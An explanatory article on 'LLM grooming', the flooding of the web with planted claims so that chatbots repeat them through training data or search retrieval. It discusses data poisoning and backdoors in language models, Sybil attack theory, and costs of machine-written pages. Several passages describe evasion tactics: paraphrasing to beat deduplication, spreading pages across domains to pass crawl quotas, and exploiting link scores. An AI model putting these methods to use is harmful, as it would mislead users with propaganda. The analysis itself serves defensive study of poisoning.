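# Deliberate flooding of the web to shape what language models learn

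## How published text reaches a chatbot's answer

LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of text so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, will repeat its claims. A model can pick up a claim from the web in two ways. In training, a crawler collects a page, the developer keeps it in the training data, and the model learns from it. In retrieval, the chatbot finds the page through a web search while answering and works from its text. The same page can be used in both ways.

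The name comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a report of 26 February 2025 on the Pravda network, a large group of sites that copy pro-Kremlin news. According to EU DisinfoLab, Sophia Freuden was the report's primary author. She and her colleagues argued that the sites were probably meant for machines because they were so awkward for people to use.

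Suppose someone registers a new domain and posts a false story that a small country has secretly sold its main port to a foreign navy. Even if nobody reads the story, there are two quite different ways it could lead a chatbot to tell someone that the port has been sold.

### The training route

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, must first collect the port story. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. On its blog, Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study in which 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of the archive.

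Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl, answering Hugo (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the archive's mailing list, explained that the archive finds page addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Neither method counts visitors, so the crawler can fetch a page with no human audience in the same way as it fetches a newspaper article, and that page can influence a model.

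Links do matter, though, and links are partly a record of human attention. The crawl is a sample of the web. In reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel described it as a sample stratified by domain, in which a domain's "harmonic centrality" decides how many of its pages get in. Common Crawl computes that score for a domain v as

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u),

summed over every other domain u, where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. Ten domains that link directly to v add 10 to its score; a hundred domains two links away add 50. One link from a well-connected site can thus be worth more than a handful from obscure ones. Common Crawl regards this score as harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, the better-known measure. Chance enters too: Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, mentioned a random factor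 alongside the ranking, and a rule that drops addresses the crawler has not come across for 13 months.

The crawl quota applies to each domain separately. The June 2026 crawl averages about 62 pages per registered domain, so if someone puts ten thousand pages on one obscure domain, most of them will stay out of the archive. More of the same pages should get in if they are spread over many domains. This is one reason to treat flooding as a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent sources.

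The archive holds raw web code, most of which developers discard. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, records how much one team removed. The team extracted the main text from each page and discarded menus and other page elements. It then blocked known spam and adult sites, removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and kept only English. These steps cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Finally, the team sorted the documents by topic and scored their quality, and 3.15 billion web documents entered the training mix.

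That is roughly one document in eighty. A single fluent page in English, such as one carrying the port story, has a better chance than that, because the discarded documents are largely copies, foreign-language text and junk. If the page were copied verbatim a thousand times, each copy would have a much worse chance, because exact deduplication keeps only one.

Removing duplicates hinders crude flooding, though the American Sunlight Project conceded in a footnote that nobody outside the companies knows whether commercial developers do this. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) from Common Crawl and found that the usual test for near-copies, which compares overlapping runs of words, misses pages that share a template but differ in the details. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of such pages, and the team added a comparison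 of meaning to catch them. A campaigner who rewords the port story for each site would presumably evade the usual test too. *Olmo 3* reports that earlier research found a high number of copies to be a weak sign of quality. The Olmo team discarded that signal, but a pipeline that used it would favor heavily copied text.

Filters differ from one developer to the next. Conventional rules would have kept 32.6% of the documents that reached that stage of CuraWeb, while the looser rules that Li and colleagues wrote to preserve technical text kept 87.3%. Quality filters mostly measure style. The Olmo 3 classifier was trained on examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and it scores a document by its resemblance to them, so a well-written lie can score well. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another recent model, does list factual accuracy among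 the qualities that its filtering model scores, but it is hard to see how such a model could assess a new claim about a port it has no information about.

If the story survives all this, it enters pretraining, where the model learns to predict each next token across the whole corpus. Each pass over the story makes the model slightly more likely to produce its wording, and perhaps its claim. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on chosen examples of good answers, which can reverse much of what it learned earlier. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens praised one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining but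 by only 2.6 after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training.

### The retrieval route

A chatbot that searches the web can answer a question about the port even if its model has learned nothing about it. When a user asks who owns the port, the chatbot turns the question into a search query. A search engine looks the query up in its index, a stored catalogue of pages its own crawler has collected, and ranks the matches. Software then copies text from a few of the top results into the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes an answer from it, often with links. Answering from documents fetched at the time of asking is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

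As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a joke article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with Germain first, based on a made-up contest. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were both repeating the result to people who asked. Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

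Here too, the page didn't need many readers, but the search engine still had to find it and rank it above others. Germain had picked a data void, a subject hardly anyone else had written about. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article naming herself champion, the chatbot kept naming Germain. He guesses that he had more "search engine juice" by then, because the BBC had run his story about the hoax and a few blogs had repeated it. His explanation fits what a ranking system would be expected to do, but it covers only one failed attempt, and nobody tested it by varying the links while keeping the text the same.

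### Delay, persistence and visibility

Germain waited a day, but the port story would take at least months to reach a chatbot's answer through training. The data behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* run to October 2025, and the report appeared in April 2026. For *Olmo 3* the gap was about a year, from December 2024 to December 2025. The archive causes little of this delay. Common Crawl finished fetching its June 2026 crawl on 18 June and announced it on 22 June. Most of the time goes into preparing the data and building the model.

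The training route is slower than the retrieval route, but its effects can last longer. Li and colleagues built their 2026 corpus from crawls made between 2013 and 2024, so a new model can still learn from a page that went offline ten years ago. A developer also cannot simply delete a claim that a model has learned, and Graf and colleagues point out that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. Still, a claim learned by one model may not reappear in the next. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cautioned in a comment that the most worrying groomed behaviours are not necessarily stable as models update and guardrails improve. On the retrieval route, a planted claim lasts as long as its page ranks in search results. A search provider can end the claim's influence by blocking the site, but the campaigner can open another.

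A searched answer can include a link to its source that a careful reader can check. In Germain's account, though, the links appear only some of the time, few people click on them, and the linked page does not always contain the claim. An answer from training normally offers no source to check, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers without recording which page changed them. If a model has learned the port story, its answer will sound as certain as one about the boiling point of water.

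### Grooming, poisoning, backdoors and belief manipulation

Writers disagree about what the term LLM grooming covers. The American Sunlight Project had mainly training data in mind. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) also includes retrieval, as does the definition at the head of this section. All of these definitions include intent. The AI critic Gary Marcus, writing with the American Sunlight Project, describes mass-produced false narratives published "with the intent of manipulating LLM outputs". A chatbot has not been groomed if it repeats an honest newspaper's error or a rumour that thousands of people posted because they believed it.

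Data poisoning, the older term in computer security, means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Danet reserves it for corrupting datasets that developers have curated, and contrasts it with flooding the open web. Graf and colleagues also use it for text planted on ordinary web pages. Their definition is more useful, since the model learns from the text in the same way however it got in. Under that definition, grooming through training data is data poisoning by an outsider with no access to the developer's systems, while grooming through retrieval is not, because it leaves the training data unchanged. The American Sunlight Project called grooming "much more covert" than data poisoning. That seems doubtful, because the pages are public and anyone can count them, although it remains hidden whether a model has learned from them.

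Poisoning can plant a backdoor or manipulate beliefs. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. For example, the model might answer normally until the phrase occurs, then produce nonsense. Belief manipulation needs no trigger and shifts what the model tells any user about a subject. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning. One set of their planted texts favoured Boeing over Airbus, and they measured whether pro-Boeing answers became more probable. Propaganda about a port would also be belief manipulation. The difference matters in practice because some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from less natural-looking attacks, such as those designed to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the belief-manipulation claims survived.

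### The chain that a campaign needs

A campaign succeeds only if every link between the published page and the user holds.

| Link | Training route | Retrieval route | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Pages go online | Pages go online | Investigations, leaks, measurements of the web |
| Collected | A crawler archives them | A search engine indexes them | Corpus audits; retrieval experiments |
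| Kept or ranked | They survive filtering and deduplication | They rank high enough for the chatbot to fetch them | Corpus audits and filter tests; retrieval experiments and tests of trust ranking |
| Learned or read | Training shifts the model's predictions | The model relies on the fetched text | Training experiments; retrieval experiments |
| Survives post-training | The effect outlasts later tuning | No learned claim to preserve | Training experiments |
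| Repeated | A user's question brings the claim out | A user's question brings the claim out | Chatbot audits |

The steps come in series, so their probabilities multiply, and one low probability can make the overall chance very small. Graf and colleagues measured part of this chain for comments planted on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the Olmo 3 filters. The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, or roughly 750 sampled pages for each planted text that gets in. This inclusion rate, the share of attempts that end up in the final corpus, depends heavily on where one starts counting. For someone who targets only pages with comment sections, it is about 4%. The owner of the port site doesn't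 need a comment section but has to get the site crawled, which these figures assume has already happened. The story would also have to pass the quality filter on its own, whereas a comment is filtered together with the page around it.

Most studies of grooming cover only one or two links in the chain from published text to chatbot answer. An investigator who obtains a contractor's plans learns what the contractor meant to do and perhaps what it published, but nothing about any model. Training experiments begin with the planted text already in the corpus. In a chatbot audit, researchers put questions to a chatbot and count the planted claims in its answers. They can't tell from this whether a claim came through training, through search, or from an unrelated site that also carries it. Sybil theory doesn't test any link, but it helps predict which systems large numbers of false sources can sway.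 Graf and colleagues followed planted text further than most, from the web page to the tuned model, but they simulated the placement, and their largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

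## The theory of fake identities, applied to a training corpus

Computer scientists had studied false identities for two decades before anyone spoke of LLM grooming. If you store a file on several strangers' computers, one bad machine can't destroy it, and if you ask several strangers to do the same calculation, you can take the most common answer. This redundancy works only if the strangers are different people. In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur (2002) argued that it is practically impossible to ensure this in a large open system. The name "Sybil" comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities, according to Haifeng Yu (2011) in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*.

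### What Douceur proved

Douceur considers a peer-to-peer network, in which computers communicate with each other directly. Each computer has information about the others only through their messages. Each message comes from an identity, a name that persists from one message to the next, and one machine can create any number of them. Douceur made the network easier to defend by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and nobody can break the encryption. These assumptions strengthen his negative result, since a real network is harder to defend.

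Without a trusted authority, a participant can test each new identity itself or take the word of identities it has already accepted. A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do under two names at once, such as finding an input for which a scrambling function gives an output ending in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking the answer takes a single step. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants, because the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest one to solve. The test holds the attacker to that number only if everyone takes it at the same time. Otherwise one machine can keep solving puzzles one after another, each under a new name.

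If a system also accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold q identities can get any number of others accepted. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can gain many identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can satisfy one group of q participants under one identity and the next group under another. With 1,000 honest participants and 10 vouchers required, it can collect 100 identities. A system that could tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile machine in 300.

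Douceur's result has exceptions. Honest participants could limit the damage if everyone had nearly equal resources, if they all tested all identities at the same time, and if each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were hostile participants. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic at scale. A central authority that ties each identity to one person would also solve the problem, and some systems rely on one implicitly. His example was a storage network that named machines by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces peer-to-peer networks' vulnerability to fake identities to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

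The web does have authorities for names. Domain registries make sure that each domain has only one holder, but they do not stop one holder from having a thousand domains.

### Fees and trust graphs

One defense is to require money or effort for each identity. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) accepted that an authority demanding payment or an official document would make attacks much harder, but they doubted that the whole world would trust any single authority and expected such demands to scare off honest users. Attackers can also buy effort cheaply. In 2011 Yu found that the market price for solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, was a few dollars.

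According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers who recommend such tests anyway aim to discourage attacks, but this doesn't help where a few identities are enough. In the Tor anonymity network, two are enough to attack a user's anonymity. Whether a fee deters an attacker therefore depends on how many identities the attack needs and what success is worth to the attacker, so a fee that deters a spammer selling pills may not deter a government.

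SybilGuard limits attackers through something scarcer than identities. Its designers drew a graph in which each point is an identity and each line joins two people who know and trust each other, such as colleagues. An attacker can create a million identities and connect them all to each other, but to get a line to an honest person, an "attack edge", the attacker has to fool someone. Only a few lines therefore connect the fake region to the honest one. If a random walk of w steps starts from a randomly chosen honest person, the probability that it ever crosses into the fake region is at most

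gw/n,

where g is the number of attack edges and n the number of honest people. With a million honest people, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is 2%. Two honest people's walks tend to meet inside the honest region, and the protocol accepts a stranger whose walk meets one's own.

On a simulated network of a million people, SybilGuard let in nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, improved the protocol and reduced this to about 10. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 real relationships, instead of 500, for the fakes to outnumber the honest users.

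Both protocols assume that the honest network has no bottlenecks. The SybilLimit paper tested this on data from two social networks and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that random walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough to mix well. It's less clear that the web meets this assumption. The news sites of a small language community, with few links from outside, might look much like a cluster of fake sites.

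### Reputation, link farms and trusted seeds

A graph with one narrow bottleneck has two sides, and its shape alone doesn't show which side is honest. SybilGuard avoids this problem by starting from the user's own position. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that reputation scores need something similar, because no symmetric score is sybilproof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives no participant special treatment, and it is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by inventing identities.

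If identities are free, an attacker can copy the entire graph, with one fake for each real participant. Because the copy has the same shape, each fake must get the same score as the participant it imitates, including the fake of whoever ranks highest. Only a score that starts from some chosen viewpoint can avoid this. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, likewise treats personalised reputations as a necessary condition.

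Search engines faced the same difficulty with PageRank, the link-based score that Google's founders devised. Picture a reader who at each step follows a random link with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's rank is the fraction of time the reader spends there. Now suppose a spammer adds S pages to an honest web of N pages. The new pages link only to themselves, and no honest page links to them. The reader can reach them only by jumping, and leaves them only by jumping, so their combined rank x satisfies

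x = (1 − ε)x + ε · S/(N + S), which gives x = S/(N + S).

A spammer who doubles the size of the web therefore gets half of all the rank, even if no honest page links to the spam. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina studied how a "spam farm" of such pages can best raise a target page's rank, and found that farms can all gain by linking to each other.

The reply was to give some pages special treatment. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen had experts pick a small set of reputable pages, then used the links from those pages to find others that were probably good. As *Topical TrustRank* explains, the method assumes that good sites seldom link to spam. Search Engine Watch reported that, starting from fewer than 200 good sites, the researchers could filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web that the search engine AltaVista had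 indexed.

Gwendolyn Farach-Colton, Martín Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, later analysed this as a game in which the spammer creates pages for free but must pay to take over existing ones. They measured a ranking's resistance by how much the spammer has to pay per unit of rank. Any ranking that doesn't use trusted pages has zero resistance, while one that gives rank only to trusted pages is immune but useless, because it ignores nearly the whole web. They proved that a version of PageRank, which they say Google used, can combine strong resistance with modest distortion if the web graph mixes fast and someone works at detecting captured pages. The spammer's best option is then to buy or hack pages that already have rank.

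Harmonic centrality, the score behind Common Crawl's quotas, is symmetric, so by Cheng and Friedman's result it can't be sybilproof. Inflating it can still take a very large number of domains. Suppose that ten million domains can each reach a well-known newspaper in four links. If the newspaper links to the site with the port story, those domains can reach the site in at most five links and add at least 2 million to its score. Each new domain that links directly to the site adds 1, so the campaigner would need about two million new domains to match the newspaper's link.

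However, the benefit of that link does not shrink when other sites share it. If the port site links to a hundred sister sites, each is at most six links away from the same ten million domains and gains about 1.7 million in harmonic centrality. Harmonic centrality lacks SybilLimit's cap on the number of fakes that can enter through one attack edge. This suggests that a campaign's few links from respectable sites may matter more than its number of domains.

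### A majority that thirty fakes overturn

A small calculation shows how much damage false identities can do when someone counts sources. Take 101 independent sources, each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and believe the majority. The majority is right if at least 51 sources are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

or about 98%. Many mediocre sources together make a very good one. Now let one person add false identities that always assert the falsehood.

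| False identities | Honest sources that must be right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 of 101 | 98% |
| 10 | 56 of 101 | 85% |
| 20 | 61 of 101 | 51% |
| 30 | 66 of 101 | 16% |
| 40 | 71 of 101 | 2% |

The honest sources are no worse than before. On average, about 61 of them are right and 40 are wrong. Adding 30 fakes more than cancels that margin of about 20, even though the fakes make up only 23% of all sources.

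If n honest sources are each right with probability p, right answers outnumber wrong ones by n(2p − 1) on average, and a campaigner needs roughly that many fakes to reduce the majority to a coin toss. Raising p to 0.9 increases the number of fakes needed from 20 to about 81. Adding honest sources also increases it. With 1,001 honest sources that are each right 60% of the time, 30 fakes have practically no effect, and it takes about 200 to reduce the majority to a coin toss.

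For all this to hold, the honest sources must be independent of each other too. If all 101 were newspapers reprinting one agency's report, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, and adding more newspapers would not change that.

### How far a training corpus resembles a vote

The web has the features that make Sybil attacks possible. Domains are cheap, and adding pages to one costs almost nothing. A developer who collects billions of pages is like Douceur's participant, who knows strangers only by what they send. If a claim appears on many sites, training gives it more weight without any check on whether one person wrote every copy.

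False identities can be a problem even when a system has a central authority. Douceur's result is about systems without one, whereas a model has a developer who can exclude any site. But Yu's survey gives the example of Amazon's recommendation system, which is centralised and can still be manipulated through false accounts, because a central operator can stop them only by tying accounts to real people. Developers could in principle tie websites to real people too, or favour sites whose owners they know.

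The comparison with a vote is weaker. Suppose that a fraction s of the text on the port says a foreign navy owns it, and the rest says the government does. If the model gives the navy probability q, its average penalty in next-token training is

−s · log q − (1 − s) · log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = s. An ideal learner would thus reproduce the proportions it has seen. In the majority example, if each source supplies one text, the 30 fakes raise the false share of the text from 40% to about 54%. A model that picks its answers at random in those proportions would give the false answer somewhat more often than before. A model that always picks the likeliest answer would switch completely, as the majority does. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these, and post-training changes the proportions again.

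Pages also lose their identity when a pipeline extracts their text for training. Thirty articles from thirty domains then look much the same as thirty from one, unless the text itself names its source. False identities help a campaign before extraction, by getting its pages past per-domain crawl quotas, blocklists and perhaps a suspicious engineer. After that, the campaign depends on repetition. A search engine, by contrast, can still weigh a page by its site, which is the idea behind domain trust.

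Filtering also makes sources count unequally. If exact deduplication reduced the 30 fakes to a single text and left the honest sources alone, the majority would again be right about 97% of the time. If a filter kept all 30 but gave each a tenth of an honest source's weight, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Filtering can also help the campaigner, because fluent fakes may pass a quality filter that removes clumsy but honest pages, and each honest page removed increases the fakes' relative weight.

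Finally, the wording of a question affects which of a model's learned associations shape its answer. A model might repeat the port story when a user asks in the style of a partisan news site, but answer a dry question about shipping law correctly. This makes it hard to say which pages the planted text should be measured against. Thousands of pages may say that the government owns the port, while none denies the secret sale, because nobody had heard of it. The campaigner's text would then be a tiny share of the pages about who owns the port, but 100% of those about the sale.

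### Share or number

These considerations lead to two different predictions. If a model reproduces proportions, as the ideal learner does, a campaign's influence should follow its share of the text on the subject, which is m/(m + h) for m planted documents and h honest ones. A campaigner who faces ten times as much honest text would then need ten times as many pages for the same influence.

Alternatively, influence might depend on the absolute number, m. Each time the model trains on the port story, its parameters shift a little towards that claim, and text about football or chemistry does little to shift them back. After enough repetitions the model may learn the claim, however large the rest of the corpus is. A larger corpus would then offer no protection, and a campaigner who knew the required number could use it for any subject.

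Some Sybil attacks require a certain share of all identities, while others require only a fixed number. An attacker needs a majority of the identities to control a majority vote, but only two to attack Tor. The theory therefore can't settle whether flooding a language model's training corpus depends on the share or the number of planted documents, but an experiment could. Researchers could train the same model on three corpora, using unrelated text to make them equal in size.

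| Corpus | Planted documents | Honest documents on the subject | Planted share | Effect if share decides | Effect if number decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 10% | Baseline | Baseline |
| B | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | Weaker than A | Same as A |
| C | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | Same as A | Stronger than A |

A fourth corpus should keep the 100 planted and 900 honest documents of corpus A and add ten times as much unrelated text. Under both predictions, this should make no difference. If the effect shrank, it would depend on the planted text's share of the whole corpus. Studies often state the dose as this share, as Graf and colleagues did. Testing a single dose stated this way can show that planted text has an effect, but not which of these quantities drives it.

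The choice of planted behaviour matters just as much. In a well-known experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of several sizes. If the trigger phrase occurs nowhere in honest text, this result can't support the number prediction over the share prediction, because planted documents make up 100% of the text containing the phrase, whether there are 250 of them or 25,000. A fair test would plant a claim that honest documents contradict, then ask the model about it in ordinary questions without a trigger.

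Both predictions may also be partly right. The number of documents might determine whether the model learns the port story at all, and the share might determine whether it favors that story over the truth. The model trained on corpus B could then continue the story when given its opening lines, yet still name the government when asked who owns the port. Researchers should therefore test both kinds of prompt, since a test using only the opening lines would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

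## What it costs to fill the web with pages

Under both predictions, a campaign gains by planting more documents, so the price of each document limits how many it can plant. A language model can now write one for less than two cents.

### The price of 3.6 million articles

The Pravda network shows how large a campaign can be. Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, gives the American Sunlight Project's figure of roughly 3.6 million articles a year on 182 domains, or about 54 articles per domain per day. Suppose that a language model wrote them all from scratch, at about 1,000 tokens each. Providers charge by the token, so the 3.6 billion tokens would cost

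3,600 · p dollars a year,

where p is the price in dollars of a million tokens of output. At $1 per million, a year's text costs $3,600, and at $10 it costs $36,000.

The machine-written pages in *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cost somewhat more. The researchers needed machine-written websites to test a detector, so they had eight language models write new text for about 15 pages on each of 1,172 sites, on a budget of $300. That is 1.7 cents a page, or about $61,000 for 3.6 million pages. However, a model first had to read and describe each original page, and some of the eight models, such as GPT-4, were expensive. A campaigner could spend less by using only the cheapest models.

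Publishing the articles also requires websites. He and Govindan put the paid plans of several AI website builders at $20 to $120 per site. The table is based on the assumptions that this price is yearly, that each domain name costs $15 a year, and that a human writer takes an hour per article and earns $10.

| Item | Quantity | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a model | 3.6 million articles | $3,600 to $61,000 |
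| Domain names | 182 | $2,730 |
| Website plans | 182 | $3,640 to $21,840 |
| Total with a model | | about $10,000 to $86,000 |
| Text from human writers | 3.6 million hours | $36 million |

The human writers cost at least 400 times as much as everything else together. The wage and the writing time are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. At $10 an hour, a writer would have to finish an article every six seconds to match 1.7 cents an article. How the website plans are billed matters more. If the builders' prices were monthly, the total cost with a language model could reach about $326,000, although a campaigner could avoid most of that by putting many sites on one server.

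This example illustrates the cost of generating text and leaves out the cost of the staff who choose the claims and keep the sites running. It is not an estimate of the Pravda network's actual budget, because that network mostly copies and translates existing articles.

### How much of the web machines have written

Many site owners have already taken advantage of these prices. Estimates of how many range from a tenth of pages to half, partly because researchers count different things and partly because their detectors make mistakes. If a detector flags a share r of all pages, wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones, and catches a share s of the machine-written ones, then the true machine-written share is

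t = (r − f)/(s − f).

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl archives and ran them through Open Pangram, a free detector. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, though people presumably wrote nearly all of those pages.

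In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had written or edited about 24% of web pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 of the same archives, taking extra pages from heavily linked domains, and corrected for both kinds of error. For pages containing English, their figures imply about 28%, nearly three times Pew's result from the same archive and the same main detector.

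Much of this gap seems to come from differences in method. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram detects about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. Using that value for s, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the archive. If Pew's sample had the same mix of short and long pages, and its short pages contained no machine-written text, the share among its longer pages would be about 22%. Different cutoffs for what counts as AI-edited may explain the rest.

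The higher estimate also seems less certain than its published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages archived before 2022, apparently because of website templates. The correction allows these error rates to shift only once after 2021. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to provide an independent check, but in the fitted model it was barely better than chance on real webpages.

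The share is higher among new pages. In Pew's July 2026 sample, it was 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also estimated roughly 35% for English websites published by mid-2025. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram's commercial detector. Their estimate is about zero for the months before ChatGPT, which suggests few false positives.

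The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and lists with publication dates. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), AI's share of new ones reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite used three detectors and measured false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% on older articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. All of the estimates above are far below that forecast.

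Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has levelled off at about half. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that the machine-written share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. If the share of new articles holds steady, the share of all pages should keep rising, but more and more slowly. Either machine-written text is spreading on pages other than dated articles, or the web is replacing its pages faster, or one of the measurements is wrong.

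A study by He and Govindan classified whole sites. It scored 15 pages per site with Binoculars and trained a classifier on the spread of the scores, which worked much better than judging single pages. On the test sites, the classifier mislabeled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. It labeled 20.9% of the sites that first appeared in the study's Common Crawl sample in early 2026 as mostly machine-written, down from 25.0% in early 2025. The decline may not be real, because the method missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 and so probably misses many recent sites.

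Pangram's commercial detector recognized new machine-written pages in a smaller test, but checking 1,320 pages cost about $100, or 7.6 cents a page. That is more than four times what He and Govindan paid to have a page written. Checking a page with Binoculars costs about 0.02 cents.

He and Govindan cite earlier research that found that much of the web in less widely used languages was machine-translated. None of the estimates above includes a separate count of such pages.

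NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps a narrower list of content farms, which are sites that mass-produce pages cheaply. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues count 3,006 of them in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. The list includes news and information sites that publish a substantial amount of undisclosed AI text with little human oversight and look like the work of journalists. An earlier count, reported in The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*, was 966.

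This is a tally of sites that NewsGuard happened to find, with no sampling and no published error rate. NewsGuard (2026) reports that Pangram's software now flags sites, analysts remove the false positives, and the list is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that pace, the whole list would have taken six to ten months to build, so some of the recent growth may come from better searching. NewsGuard also sells the list, which gives it an interest in a large number. Still, 3,006 sites is less than one in ten thousand of the domains in Common Crawl's June archive.

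| Study | Sample | Detector | False positives | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% of pages, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 4.5% to 28.5% for Open Pangram on pages with English, then corrected | 24% of pages, August 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples of new English sites, 2022–2025 | Pangram v3 | Near zero, judging by the period before ChatGPT | 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
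| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and lists, 2020–2026 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 1.4% to 1.8% | About half of new articles |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with English text, 2020–2026 | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 20.9% of newly seen sites, early 2026 |

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors, so a large share of machine-written text doesn't imply that much of the web is false. Most of this text is ordinary, and a campaign's pages are harder to pick out than they would have been when machine writing was unusual.

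### Rewording makes one source look like many

Before language models, a campaigner who wanted many varied messages had to pay people to write them. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off between volume and variety in political campaigns on social media. Large campaigns relied on templates, and the identical posts exposed them. A language model can now reword one message thousands of times at almost no extra cost. The same should be true of web pages.

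The usual test for near-copies compares runs of words. The sentence "The government secretly sold the country's main port to a foreign navy" contains ten runs of three words. If a second site changes "navy" to "fleet", nine of the ten runs remain, and software can easily match the two sentences. A third site might publish "The nation's largest harbor now quietly belongs to another state's warships." This makes nearly the same claim but shares no three-word run with the original, so the test does not match them.

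In the earlier example, 30 fakes usually overturned the majority among 101 honest sources, unless exact deduplication merged the fakes into one. Exact deduplication can't merge paraphrases, and 30 paraphrases cost 51 cents at 1.7 cents each.

Human readers can also mistake paraphrases of one story for the work of separate reporters, though they would easily recognize identical articles as copies. But separate reporters would bring different details. A model that only rewords a story has no details to add unless it invents them, so its versions would either name the same buyer, price and date or contradict each other at random.

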